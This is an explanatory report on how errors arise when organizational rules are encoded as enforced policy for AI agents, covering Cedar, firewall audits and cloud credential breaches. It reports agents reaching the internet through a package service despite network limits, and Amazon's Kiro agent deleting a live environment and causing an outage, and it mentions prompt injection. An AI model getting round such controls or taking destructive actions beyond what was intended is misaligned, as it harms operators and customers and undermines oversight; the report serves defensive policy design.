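# How errors enter when an organization's rules become enforced policy for AI agents

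## From an organization's rule to a check on an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions such as sending a payment, changing a customer's record or running a command on a server. Organizations already have rules for such actions. They wrote most of these rules in ordinary language, in handbooks and contracts, for employees who could ask a colleague when a case was unclear. To hold an agent to the same rules, an organization can turn them into code and have a program check each action against that code before the action takes effect. An error can enter at any of the several steps between what a manager had in mind and what the program checks.

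An agent acts by sending a *tool call*, a request to one tool with named arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The *written rule* is the rule in ordinary language, whether in a handbook, a contract or the agent's own instructions. *Intent* is what the people responsible for the rule would want to allow or refuse, including in cases they never wrote down. A *formal policy* is the rule in a language that a program can evaluate to "allow" or "deny", and the *policy engine* is the program, outside the agent, that evaluates it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes such an engine in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which it sells to companies that run agents. The distinction between written rule and formal policy is older than agents. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies,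 distinguishes "natural language policies" from "digital policies" and warns that the former may be ambiguous and hard to encode.

### Instructions in a prompt and checks outside the model

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to put it in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. A capable model will usually follow the rule, but nothing forces it to. The model may misread the rule or lose track of it. It may also follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, a technique called prompt injection.

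A check outside the model works differently. The model only produces text, and other software turns that text into the tool call that moves money or deletes a file. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives this as the reason for placing the control at that point, since the call has to pass the policy engine whatever the model has been led to attempt. Anthropic likewise states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not affect what the surrounding program allows.

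*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, takes this furthest. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. The protection should then hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, an honest mistake or a goal that the model should not have. This approach requires more precise rules. A model that reads "do not share sensitive data" can make a sensible guess about what is sensitive in a given case, while a policy engine needs a definition. The paper also concedes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people meant, so an engine can work correctly and still enforce a mistaken rule.

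### How the engine reaches a decision

Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, has *permit* rules, which grant access, and *forbid* rules, which block it. Either kind can specify who is making the request (the "principal"), the action and its target, and can add further conditions. According to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the engine allows a request if at least one permit matches and no forbid does, and denies it otherwise. The order of the rules makes no difference. In the paper's example, a to-do list application has one permit that lets any user create a list and one forbid that stops interns from doing so. An intern's request to create a list matches both, so the engine denies it.

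Sets make the consequences easier to see. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the sets of requests that match each permit, and F₁, F₂ and so on the sets that match each forbid. The *permit set* P, all the requests that the policy allows, is then

P = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

where ∪ joins sets together and \ removes the second set from the first. A new permit can only enlarge P or leave it alone, and a new forbid can only shrink it or leave it alone. It also follows that nobody can use a permit to make an exception to a forbid. If a company forbids refunds by contractors and later adds a permit for one trusted contractor, the engine still refuses that contractor until someone edits the forbid.

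Cloud providers use much the same logic in identity and access management (IAM), the systems that decide which person or program may do what in a customer's cloud account. AWS (2025) says that its system denies requests by default, that an explicit "allow" can lift this denial, and that an explicit "deny" overrides any "allow". Unlike Cedar, AWS gives the account's root user full access from the start. Also unlike Cedar, where an organization has set limits across its accounts, those limits must allow the request as well, so a single matching permission may not be enough. Claude Code adds a third outcome, asking a human, and checks its rules in the order deny, ask, allow.

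A policy can refer only to things that the engine has data about. In Cedar, a *schema* lists them: the kinds of user and resource, their attributes, and the actions that exist. A validator checks the policy against the schema and catches a misspelled attribute or a comparison between a number and a word. AgentCore generates the schema automatically from the descriptions of the agent's tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary conditions in AgentCore can use little beyond the current call's inputs and the caller's identity.

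### Wrong permits and wrong denials

Let I be the set of requests that the people responsible for a rule would want to allow. With a perfect policy, P and I would be the same set. Where they differ, they can differ in two directions:

- wrong permits = P \ I, the requests that the policy allows and the intent forbids
- wrong denials = I \ P, the requests that the policy refuses and the intent allows

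A policy wrongly allows an action when a permit rule is too broad, or when a forbid rule is missing or too narrow. Wrong denials come from permit rules that are missing or too narrow, or from forbid rules that are too broad.

Software can examine only one of these sets, P. Cutler and colleagues built Cedar so that a program can translate policies into logical formulas and test whether two of them allow exactly the same requests. If they don't, the program produces a specific request that one allows and the other doesn't. This works well for comparing an old P with a new one, but there is no formula for I, which exists partly in the minds of people who have never thought about most of the requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even the narrower comparison, between the written rule and the formal policy, has no direct mechanical test, because the rule's wording is open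 to more than one reading.

People therefore find most errors by running into them, and they run into mistaken refusals much more often than mistaken permits. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Someone who is refused access for a legitimate task will notice and complain, but normal use seldom includes attempts at access that should be denied, so a mistaken permit can stay in place for years. They used this to argue for denial by default, because a mistake in a system that grants access case by case tends to cause a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed. Denial by default limits the harm from forgetting to write a permit, but not from writing one too broadly.

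An agent that looks for any way to finish a task may use a wrong permit sooner than an employee would, but the call succeeds and the log records an ordinary approval. AWS lets customers test a policy in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, but wrong permits are harder to spot in that log than refusals of legitimate work, because they look like every other approval. Wrong denials can also go unnoticed. AgentCore hides from the agent any tool that the policy would always refuse, so if a policy is far too strict, the agent may never offer to do part of its job and the policy may produce no refusals.

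### A refund rule, worked through

Take an invented online shop whose handbook contains this sentence: "Support staff may refund small orders without asking a manager." Among employees it has never caused trouble. The shop now gives its support staff an agent with a tool called process_refund, which takes an order number and an amount, and someone has to turn the sentence into a policy. A first attempt in Cedar might be:

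```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.team == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

When a call arrives, the software in front of the tool turns it into a request for the engine to evaluate. In a similar refund example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, the call's login token identifies the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, and the arguments go into the "context". The engine then tests each condition. The policy above is short and readable, and it settles several questions that the handbook left open.

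Suppose the head of support defines "small" as up to $50. The handbook's rule is about small *orders*, but the tool call contains the size of the *refund*, and the order's total is in a database that the engine does not consult. The policy author could add the total as an argument of the tool, but the agent would fill it in, so the limit would be only as reliable as the agent. AWS stresses in its own examples that the model generates the arguments but cannot alter the claims in a login token. The policy author therefore limits the refund instead, and the formal policy now covers a different quantity from the written rule.

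The policy can also use the wrong unit. The limit of 5000 is written in cents, so the intended maximum refund is $50. If the tool counts in whole dollars, the same line allows refunds of up to $5,000. The validator will accept the policy either way, because it checks that the amount is a whole number but has no information about its unit.

The limit could apply per refund, per order or per day. A standard Cedar policy checks one request at a time, so if it allows one $45 refund, it also allows ten. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension that can keep a running total within a single session, over a window of at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and the total restarts at zero in each new session. A daily limit per employee therefore needs a count kept elsewhere, perhaps in the refund tool.

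The term "support staff" is also ambiguous. If the agent uses the login of the employee it is working for, the policy checks that employee's team, which seems right except perhaps when the employee is a trainee. If the agent has its own account, somebody must decide whether that account belongs to the support team. If the shop later lets customers chat with the agent directly, no member of staff takes part in the refund, and the handbook's author never considered whether the rule covers that case. An administrator who sets the account's team to "support" to make the tool work has decided that it does, possibly without realizing it.

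"Without asking a manager" also implies that a larger refund is allowed if a manager approves it. But the policy blocks every refund above the limit, even an approved one.

Now suppose that the tool does count in the smallest unit of each order's currency. Two requests arrive.

In the first, an employee's agent asks to refund 4500 cents ($45) on an order for a $900 laptop whose buyer has complained about a scratch. The engine allows it because the employee is on the support team and 4500 is below 5000. Twenty such calls would refund the entire laptop. The head of support would have wanted a manager to review the request, because a $900 order is not small. It therefore belongs to P \ I, which makes it a wrong permit.

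The second request is to refund a 300-kronor order from the shop's Swedish site, worth roughly $30. The amount is 30,000 in öre, the Swedish equivalent of cents. The engine compares 30,000 with 5000 and denies the refund. Nobody at the company would object to this refund, so the request belongs to I \ P and the denial is wrong.

The Swedish team reports its problem the same morning. Nobody reports the laptop, because the customer is happy and the agent has announced a success. A hurried administrator then raises the limit to 30,000 to help the Swedish team. The complaints stop, but every employee in the United States can now refund $300. Repairs that respond only to complaints tend to enlarge P, and they can replace a visible error with one that nobody notices.

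### Where errors can enter

The refund rule went wrong in several places. Errors can enter at eight points between intent and enforcement, and they need different remedies.

1. Someone states the rule. A word such as "small" may have no agreed meaning, and an exception that every employee takes for granted may never reach the page.

2. The author chooses what to encode. Some conditions need facts that the engine lacks, like the order total. Others, such as whether data is "sensitive", depend on context that a formal language cannot easily express. The author then leaves the condition out or puts something measurable in its place.

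3. A person or a model translates the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors whenever people must restate their needs in a very different specification language. One of AWS's examples is a refund policy meant for gold *or* platinum customers whose author wrote *and*. No customer is both, so the policy allows nothing.

4. The author matches names to real things. Hu and colleagues give the case of two organizations that use "Job Lead" and "Task Lead" for the same position, so that a rule written with one title fails for holders of the other. In Claude Code, one tool appears on screen as "Stop Task" while its actual name is TaskStop, and a rule that uses the label on the screen matches nothing.

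5. The engine combines the rules. Each may be reasonable by itself. In another of AWS's examples, a permit lets gold customers have refunds under $100, and a forbid blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they leave gold customers with no refunds at all.

6. The checks have to cover every route to the action. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation. A Claude Code rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. In an incident at OpenAI that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes, the network restrictions blocked agents from connecting to the internet directly, and the agents got there through a shared service for downloading software packages.

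7. Something changes later. Employees move to other teams, the shop opens a Swedish site, a tool gains a new argument. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, expressly allows the set of available tools to change over time. A policy that matched its intent on the day of its approval can stop matching it without anyone editing a line.

8. Someone reviews the policy and misses the error. AWS shows an edit to a discount policy that had excluded limited-edition products. The new version excludes them only when the order also exceeds 200 units. The added condition looks like a restriction, yet it narrows the exclusion, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis tool flags the new policy as more permissive. Whether the company wanted it to be more permissive is a question that the reviewer still has to answer.

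## What audits of corporate firewalls found

For decades companies have turned security rules into enforced policy in their firewalls, which control the connections between a company's network and the internet. Companies rarely share these rule lists, so outsiders can seldom measure their quality. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, published the first such measurement, *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), and a larger follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010).

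### When the first matching rule decides

A firewall rule specifies a source, a destination, a service (such as web traffic or email) and an action. According to *Wall-PROV* (Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker, 2026), the firewall checks each connection against the rules from the top of the list down, applies the first one that matches and ignores the rest. The order of the rules therefore matters, unlike in Cedar.

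Suppose a company wants a partner firm to reach all its servers except payroll, and has this list:

| Rule | From | To | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere | web server | web | allow |
| 2 | partner | any server | any | allow |
| 3 | partner | payroll server | any | deny |
| 4 | anywhere | anywhere | any | deny |

A connection from the partner to the payroll server does not match rule 1, because the destination is different. It matches rule 2, so the firewall allows it and checks no further rules. Rule 3, which was written to block this connection, never has an effect. If rule 3 came before rule 2, the firewall would protect payroll and still let the partner reach the other servers. The error can go unnoticed because a manager who checks whether the list has a rule about payroll will find one, and the partner has no reason to report a problem.

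In the notation of sets, let Mᵢ be the connections that match rule i. The rule decides only the connections that no earlier rule has caught:

Dᵢ = Mᵢ \ (M₁ ∪ … ∪ Mᵢ₋₁)

The permit set P is the union of Dᵢ over all "allow" rules. In the example, M₃ lies inside M₂, so D₃ is empty.

The researchers Al-Shaer and Hamed, whose classification Al Farooq and colleagues use, call this *shadowing*, which occurs when an earlier rule with a different action covers everything that a later rule matches. If both rules have the same action, the later one is merely *redundant*. Two rules with different actions that partly overlap form a *correlation*. For example, if one rule allows everything from the partner and another denies file transfers from anyone, whichever comes first determines whether the partner's file transfers are allowed. In a *generalization*, a broad rule follows a narrower one that has the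 opposite action. Rule 4 is a deliberate generalization of rules 1 and 2, included to deny whatever the rules above it have not allowed.

*Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) points out that software can find all four patterns in a firewall because network addresses and service numbers come from finite ranges. The software cannot determine which of the patterns the company wanted.

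### Thirty-seven rule sets and twelve errors

The 2004 study covers 37 rule sets for Check Point's FireWall-1. They date from 2000 and 2001 and come from telecommunications, finance, energy, media, car and healthcare companies, and from research labs, universities and security consultancies. The shortest has 5 rules, the longest has 2,671, and the average is 144.

Wool did not know what each organization wanted its firewall to do, or even which machines were web servers and which were desktops. Wool therefore counted 12 types of violation of widely accepted guidelines, as an outside auditor would. Some concern the firewall itself, such as letting administrators log in over unencrypted connections or from more than five machines. Others concern the traffic it allows through, such as Windows file sharing, which attackers often target. Three come from checkboxes in Check Point's software that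 add very broad rules without showing them in the rule list.

Nine of the 12 errors each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of firewalls both had a rule that allowed "Any" service to enter the network and accepted insecure connections to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just one error.

Two errors were even more common, though Wool concedes that they are somewhat controversial. The first was an outbound rule with the destination "Any". An administrator may write such a rule to let staff browse the web, taking "Any" to mean anywhere on the internet, but the software applies it to every address on every network attached to the firewall. More than 86% of these firewalls had more than two network connections, and companies typically use the third for their public servers. The rule then also gives staff free access to those servers, and often gives the servers free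 access to the internal network. The second error was using named groups of addresses that include machines on more than one side of the firewall. This causes trouble for the same reason, because administrators usually write rules assuming that a name refers only to machines inside or only to machines outside.

### The larger follow-up

For the 2010 article, Wool examined 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. Eight of the original 12 errors could occur only on Check Point's product, so Wool drew up a new list of 36 that could occur on either. A longer technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009, in a version dated 2018), defines all 36. Twenty-one concern traffic entering the company's network, nine concern traffic leaving it, and five concern traffic between internal networks. The remaining error is having any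 rule that allows every service to every destination.

A company with a website has to let web traffic in, but only to its web servers, and very few networks have hundreds of those. Wool therefore counted an error if a firewall let web traffic reach more than 256 addresses, and used the same threshold for several other services. Each type of error counted once per firewall, however many rules caused it.

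| Error | Share of firewalls |
|---|---|
| More than 256 addresses can send email directly to the outside | over 80% |
| Outbound peer-to-peer file sharing | over 60% |
| A rule that allows any service to any destination | over 60% |
| Inbound email, file transfers or address lookups can reach more than 256 addresses | over 45% for each |
| Inbound Windows file sharing and related services | 42% |

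In the first study, from 2004, rule sets from newer versions of Check Point's software had fewer errors on average than those from older versions (7.17 versus 9.63), but this result did not repeat. The newer software had switched off three risky settings by default and added a setup wizard that wrote two protective rules, so an administrator who accepted its suggestions would have avoided five of the 12 errors. The average fell by only about half that number, most likely because companies that upgraded kept their old rules.

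In the follow-up, the software version made no significant difference for either vendor. Wool's explanation is that eight of the original errors depended on global options, whose defaults had improved. All 36 errors on the new list came from rules that administrators wrote themselves, and the part of the software used to write those rules had not changed.

### Complexity and errors

Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. The 2004 study measures complexity as

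RC = Rules + Objects + Interfaces × (Interfaces − 1) / 2

*Rules* is the number of rules, *Objects* is the number of named addresses and address groups that the rules can refer to, and *Interfaces* is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces, since traffic may pass between any two of them.

This formula does not work for Cisco's firewalls, which have a separate rule list for each interface and no comparable database of objects. The follow-up replaces it with a measure called firewall complexity, which has one version for each vendor:

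FC (Check Point) = Rules × Interfaces + Objects

FC (Cisco) = Lines − 50

*Lines* is the length of the configuration file, and the 50 allows for standard text that has little to do with filtering.

A Check Point firewall with 100 rules, 500 objects and 3 interfaces has an RC of 100 + 500 + 3 = 603 and an FC of 100 × 3 + 500 = 800. With 12 interfaces instead of 3, RC rises only to 666, while FC rises to 1,700. Wool considered a firewall with 12 interfaces much more complex than one with 3, and this was another reason to change the formula.

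The fitted lines are:

- 2004: errors ≈ ln(RC) + 1.5, out of 12
- 2010: errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10, out of 36

For the firewall with three interfaces, they give about 8 errors out of 12 and 13 out of 36. In the 2004 sample, every rule set with three errors or fewer had an RC below 100, but two others below 100 had six or more, so small size did not guarantee few errors. *Case Studies of SCADA Firewall Configurations and the Implications for Best Practices* (Ranathunga, Roughan and colleagues, 2016) found the same in firewalls that protect industrial control systems, where even simple configurations let through services that nobody had meant to enable. This happened partly because Cisco's firewalls can allow traffic implicitly, based on the trust level assigned to each interface.

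Wool calls the newer formula a "crude but fairly accurate prediction", which is too favorable. Neither study reports a correlation coefficient. At an FC of 1,000, the formula predicts 14 errors, but Wool's plotted band of one standard deviation runs from about 8 to about 21.

Larger rule sets would contain more errors even if administrators wrote every rule with the same care. If each rule has a 1% chance of causing a certain error, a list of 10 rules has about a 10% chance of containing that error, and a list of 100 rules has about a 63% chance. This explains part of the relationship between size and errors, though Wool may also be right in concluding that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage effectively.

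This matters for Wool's main recommendation, to install a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding more rules to the existing one. By the 2010 formula, the firewall with 12 interfaces has about 16 errors. If it were split into two firewalls, each with 50 rules, 250 objects and 6 interfaces, each would have an FC of 550 and about 12 errors, or about 24 in total. The split would therefore increase the total number of errors, but each error would expose a smaller part of the network, which could well justify it.

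*Unraveling the Complexity of Network Management* (Benson, Akella and Maltz, 2009) compared seven university and company networks and found that the length of the configuration files did not predict how many steps a management task took. One university with short files had one of the most complicated networks, and another with long files had one of the simplest. The number of cross-references between parts of the configuration was a better predictor. The study was about the difficulty of managing routers, not errors in firewalls, but the result casts some doubt on a measure based on counting lines.

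*Management Plane Analytics* (Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues, 2015) gives more support to Wool. They analyzed 17 months of records from over 850 networks at one large online company and concluded that more devices, more frequent changes and more kinds of change each led to more trouble tickets. Changes to access lists had a moderately high impact, although most of the 51 network operators they surveyed had expected a low one. But tickets record only problems that a user or a monitoring system has noticed, so the study reflects outages and wrongly blocked traffic much better than wrongly allowed traffic.

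### The limits of an outside audit

The organizations in Wool's samples were willing to pay for an audit or auditing software, and some already felt that their rules had become unmanageable. Wool acknowledges that this may have biased the sample toward complex and badly configured firewalls. Wool also co-founded AlgoSec, which sells the software used in the follow-up, and was its chief technology officer. The articles disclose this, but AlgoSec's business benefits from a finding that administrators cannot cope with complex rule sets. Confidentiality agreements also limited what Wool could publish about the rule sets. In defense of the results, Wool cites the success of internet worms such as Blaster, which a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked.

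Even with a perfect sample, the audits would not measure how often firewalls allowed connections that companies did not intend to allow, because Wool checked the firewalls against general guidelines rather than each company's intent. The two can differ in either direction. Wool notes that letting many machines send email directly, the most common error on the list, may be appropriate for a small company. Conversely, a rule that lets a partner into the payroll server over a single well-secured service might violate no guideline, even if the company never intended to allow it. The list of 36 errors also leaves out connections that were wrongly blocked. The percentages therefore show how often companies departed from standard advice, and they are neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the firewalls departed from what the companies wanted.

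### Newer measurements

In *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (2026), FireMon, which sells software for managing firewall policies, reported on 9.2 million checks of its customers' firewalls. It also found that 17% of rules were redundant or shadowed, 45% had no owner or documentation, and 69% were unused. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, "unused" means that no traffic matched the rule during the measurement period. Many of these rules still allow connections that nobody needs any more.

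In FireMon's 2025 figures, published through Business Wire, the failure rate was almost the same, at 60%, but the share of unused rules was only 30%. It seems unlikely that this share more than doubled in about a year. A change in the customers or the method is more likely, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. FireMon says the 2025 figures describe firewalls before its product optimized them, so they too come from companies that had sought help.

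The best recent evidence comes from a study that measured firewalls from the outside, without needing their owners' cooperation (Deng, Pu and colleagues, 2025). A company that lets its staff browse the web has to let the replies back in, and on simpler firewalls this takes a separate rule. If that rule is too broad, it also admits connections started by outsiders. *Beyond the Horizon* scanned the internet for services that were unreachable by ordinary connections but reachable through such a gap, and found more than two million across 15,837 separately run networks.

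These cases are closer to true wrong permits than anything on Wool's lists. The firewall refuses ordinary connections to the same service, which is good evidence that somebody meant to keep outsiders away from it. The owners also seem to have relied on that protection. Of 338 databases of one common type exposed this way, 100 (30%) required no login, compared with 8% of openly reachable databases of that type.

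Administrators who replied to Deng and colleagues most often blamed carelessness for the faulty rules. The researchers also found such rules in popular online advice and in a standard system image from a large cloud provider, which later removed it. One administrator knew about the gap but had to leave it open because of a bug in the firewall. The team monitored with decoy machines for four months and saw no sign of large-scale attacks by this route. They notified the operators of all the networks, but the number of exposed machines in the worst-affected networks fell by only about 5% within four weeks. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's point about how long rules that mistakenly allow access can last.

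Gaps can also arise where nobody has written a rule. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source applications for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and found 634 network misconfigurations. By default, Kubernetes lets every component in a group of machines connect to every other, so an application that comes without a network policy leaves all of those connections open.

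Overly broad access was still common in 2025 and 2026, in data from sources with and without a commercial interest. None of these newer studies tests the link Wool found between complexity and errors.

### Which findings apply to agents

Most of Wool's errors are "allow" rules that cover too much, and such rules are just as harmful in a language where rule order does not matter. A Cedar permit that leaves the action open covers every tool the agent has, including any added later, much as "Any" covered the network with the public servers. Users of coding agents also approve very broad rules to avoid interruptions. The complexity formulas do not transfer, since an agent's policy has no network interfaces, but a policy with more permits is still more likely to contain one that is too broad. The result on software versions should also apply, since people write the permits themselves whatever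 the engine's defaults are.

The payroll mistake, by contrast, depends on rule order. In Cedar, rule 3 would be a forbid and would protect the payroll server wherever it appeared in the policy. AWS's cloud permissions and Claude Code's rules work the same way. In these systems, a broad denial can still override a narrower permission and wrongly block a request. But a broad permission can't override a narrower denial, which is the more dangerous form of shadowing. FireMon's 17% is therefore a poor guide to policies of this kind.

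Some AI software uses ordered lists of rules. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* applies the firewall classification to the rule language of Semantic Router, a system that directs requests to AI models. If the first matching rule decides the outcome, a broad rule near the top can disable a more careful one below it, as in a firewall.

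## Credentials that reach further than their purpose: Capital One, Kiro and PocketOS

A firewall allows or blocks traffic mainly by network address, while access in a cloud account, where a company rents computers and storage from a provider, depends mainly on identity. Every request comes with a credential, and the permissions attached to that credential determine whether the request succeeds. A permission that is too broad causes the same trouble as "Any" in a firewall rule, and anyone who holds the credential can use it.

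### What a credential allows

In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a *role* is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The administrator who creates a role specifies who may take it on and what it permits. When a program on a server takes on the role, AWS issues a temporary credential, which the program uses to sign each request. An *access token* is a simpler credential, a long string of characters that a customer generates on a service's website and stores in a program or file. Many are "bearer" tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them.

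In both cases the service confirms that the credential is genuine and checks whether its permissions allow the request. It doesn't consider why the credential was created, so naming a role "thumbnail-maker" doesn't limit what the role can do. A credential's purpose is part of the intent, while its permissions are the formal policy. An employee whose login allows too much will usually keep to its purpose anyway, because that purpose is the employee's job, but this doesn't restrain a thief or a faulty program.

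Suppose the online shop from the refund example has a program that makes small versions of its product photos. The program reads from one storage folder, or "bucket", called photos and writes to another called thumbnails. An administrator might give its role this permission:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
  "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::photos/*",
               "arn:aws:s3:::thumbnails/*"]
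}
```

S3 is Amazon's storage service, where GetObject reads a file and PutObject writes one. The asterisk is a *wildcard*, which matches any text, so each address covers every file in its bucket, as intended. But the permission is too broad, because AWS allows every listed action on every listed resource. Two actions and two buckets make four pairings, and the program needs only two of them. The other two let it read the thumbnails, which is harmless, and overwrite the original photos, which could destroy the shop's only copies. Two separate statements, one for each action and its bucket, would prevent this.

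A hurried administrator might instead write "s3:\*" for the action and "\*" for the resource. If the service has 100 operations and the shop has 40 buckets, the role now allows up to 4,000 combinations of operation and bucket, including deleting the customers' invoices. The thumbnails still appear on the website, so nobody has a reason to look at the permission again. The wildcards also match anything added later. If the shop creates a bucket of scanned passports next year, the thumbnail program will be able to read them.

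Some credentials can carry further limits. Microsoft (2023) describes links to its cloud storage that can restrict which files and operations are allowed, which network a request can come from and how long the link works. The company recommends a lifetime of an hour or less. A short lifetime reduces the harm from a leaked credential, but it doesn't stop a program from misusing the credential before it expires.

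### Capital One's firewall role

Capital One, a large US credit card issuer, stored customer data in storage buckets rented from AWS. In March 2019 an intruder obtained the credential of one role in the bank's account and used it to copy files. The files contained personal information on 98 million Americans, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling on the intruder's sentence.

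The role belonged to a web application firewall, a program that filters the traffic reaching a website. Such a firewall may need to read its settings from storage or save its logs there, but it has no obvious use for credit card applications. Martini (2019), the FBI agent on the case, reported in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* that the role could list the names of more than 700 buckets and copy the contents of some of them. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes broader access, with the role able to list and read the files in any bucket. Martini's account is safer to rely on because it is a sworn statement based partly on the bank's own tests.

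Most of the copied data came from credit card applications and included names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. Capital One had encrypted some of the most sensitive fields or replaced them with substitute values. Even so, the bank told Martini that the files included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

The policy engine worked correctly throughout, approving requests from a valid role for actions that the role's permissions allowed. Capital One's logs recorded data being copied on March 22. The bank learned of it on July 17, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data seemed to be on a public website.

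The former Amazon engineer who breached Capital One collected credentials from at least 200 organizations and copied data from at least 30. The Ninth Circuit notes that the intruder copied data only where the credentials permitted it. Both numbers are minimums, so they do not give a reliable ratio, but they are consistent with many of the other credentials being too narrow to expose any stored files. At some organizations, the stolen credentials also let the intruder start new servers, which mined cryptocurrency at the victims' expense.

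AWS blamed Capital One. In a reply to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach* (Stella, 2019), AWS cited an error in the firewall's setup and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". AWS had an obvious interest in this explanation, but "likely" is the right word, because AWS could inspect the role's permissions and could only guess what the bank had intended. Banking Dive reported AWS's position that only customers really know "what they intended with resources under their control". That is true, and it limits what any provider can check on a customer's behalf. It does not settle whether AWS should have made broad permissions harder to grant, and AWS promised to do more to help customers reduce them.

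The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), looked at how the bank managed the risk. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) contains findings that Capital One neither admitted nor denied:

- Around 2015, the bank moved its systems to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks.
- Its network controls, its protection against data loss and its handling of alerts were inadequate.
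- Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and did not report effectively on those they found.
- When the auditors did raise certain concerns, the board failed to hold management accountable.

These findings suggest why a role like this could go uncorrected. The bank's auditors missed some problems, and the process also failed when they reported others. The findings do not mention the role's permissions, so they are not independent evidence that the role was too broad. The OCC (2020) also imposed an $80 million penalty. It later ended the order after concluding that the bank no longer needed the extra oversight, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

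A credential can expose too much even when nobody breaks in. In 2023, TechTarget reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link to training data that opened an entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Microsoft acknowledged that an automated scan had already flagged the link, but that the finding was incorrectly marked as a false positive.

### Permissions without a use

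Capital One's logs show that at least some of the role's permissions had no ordinary use. The bank told Martini that the firewall role was not normally used to list buckets. Between January 1 and July 20, 2019, the role was used to open one of the stolen files only once, on the day the intruder copied it.

This suggests recording what a role does for a few months and then removing the permissions it has not used. Let U be the set of requests the role makes during that period. The engine allowed these requests, so U lies inside the permit set P, and the candidates for removal are P \ U. In early 2019, this method would have identified the firewall role's permission to list buckets as unused, and removing it would have made the intruder's search harder.

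But U can differ from the intent I. A role may need some permissions only once a year, to close the accounts, or only in an emergency, to restore a backup. Removing them causes a wrong denial just when the role needs them. Relying on U can also preserve a permission the role shouldn't have. The intruder's requests were part of the record from March 22 onward, so a count that began that week would have classed listing buckets as a permission in use.

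The method suits a program that repeats the same few requests every day. An agent's requests depend on the tasks people give it and how it chooses to do them, so three months of logs predict its needs in the fourth month less reliably. The logs may also include requests the agent should never have made, and a tool that treats past use as evidence of need would keep the permissions that allowed them.

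### Two accounts of Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and that its own engineers use. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that AWS engineers let Kiro make some changes in mid-December 2025, and the agent opted to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. The newspaper first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. Citing that February report, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and could make changes without a second person's approval.

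Amazon replied that the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026) identifies the region as one of Amazon's two in mainland China. Amazon said the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and "not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected".

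The two accounts are consistent on the main event. The newspaper describes what the agent did, and Amazon explains why nothing prevented it. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and saying that the role was broader than expected amounts to admitting a wrong permit. The deletion required both the permission and Kiro's choice to use it. Cost Explorer would have kept running if Kiro had chosen differently, or if its role had been narrow enough for AWS to refuse the request.

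The disagreement is therefore mostly about which of the two causes is to blame. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is right about the permission, since an engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer might not have done so, because people seldom repair a live service by deleting it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

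Amazon's explanation also leaves unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. The company says Kiro requests authorization before acting unless the user changes that setting. A broad role does not turn off those requests, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. The employee said the engineers let the agent work without intervention, which suggests the second.

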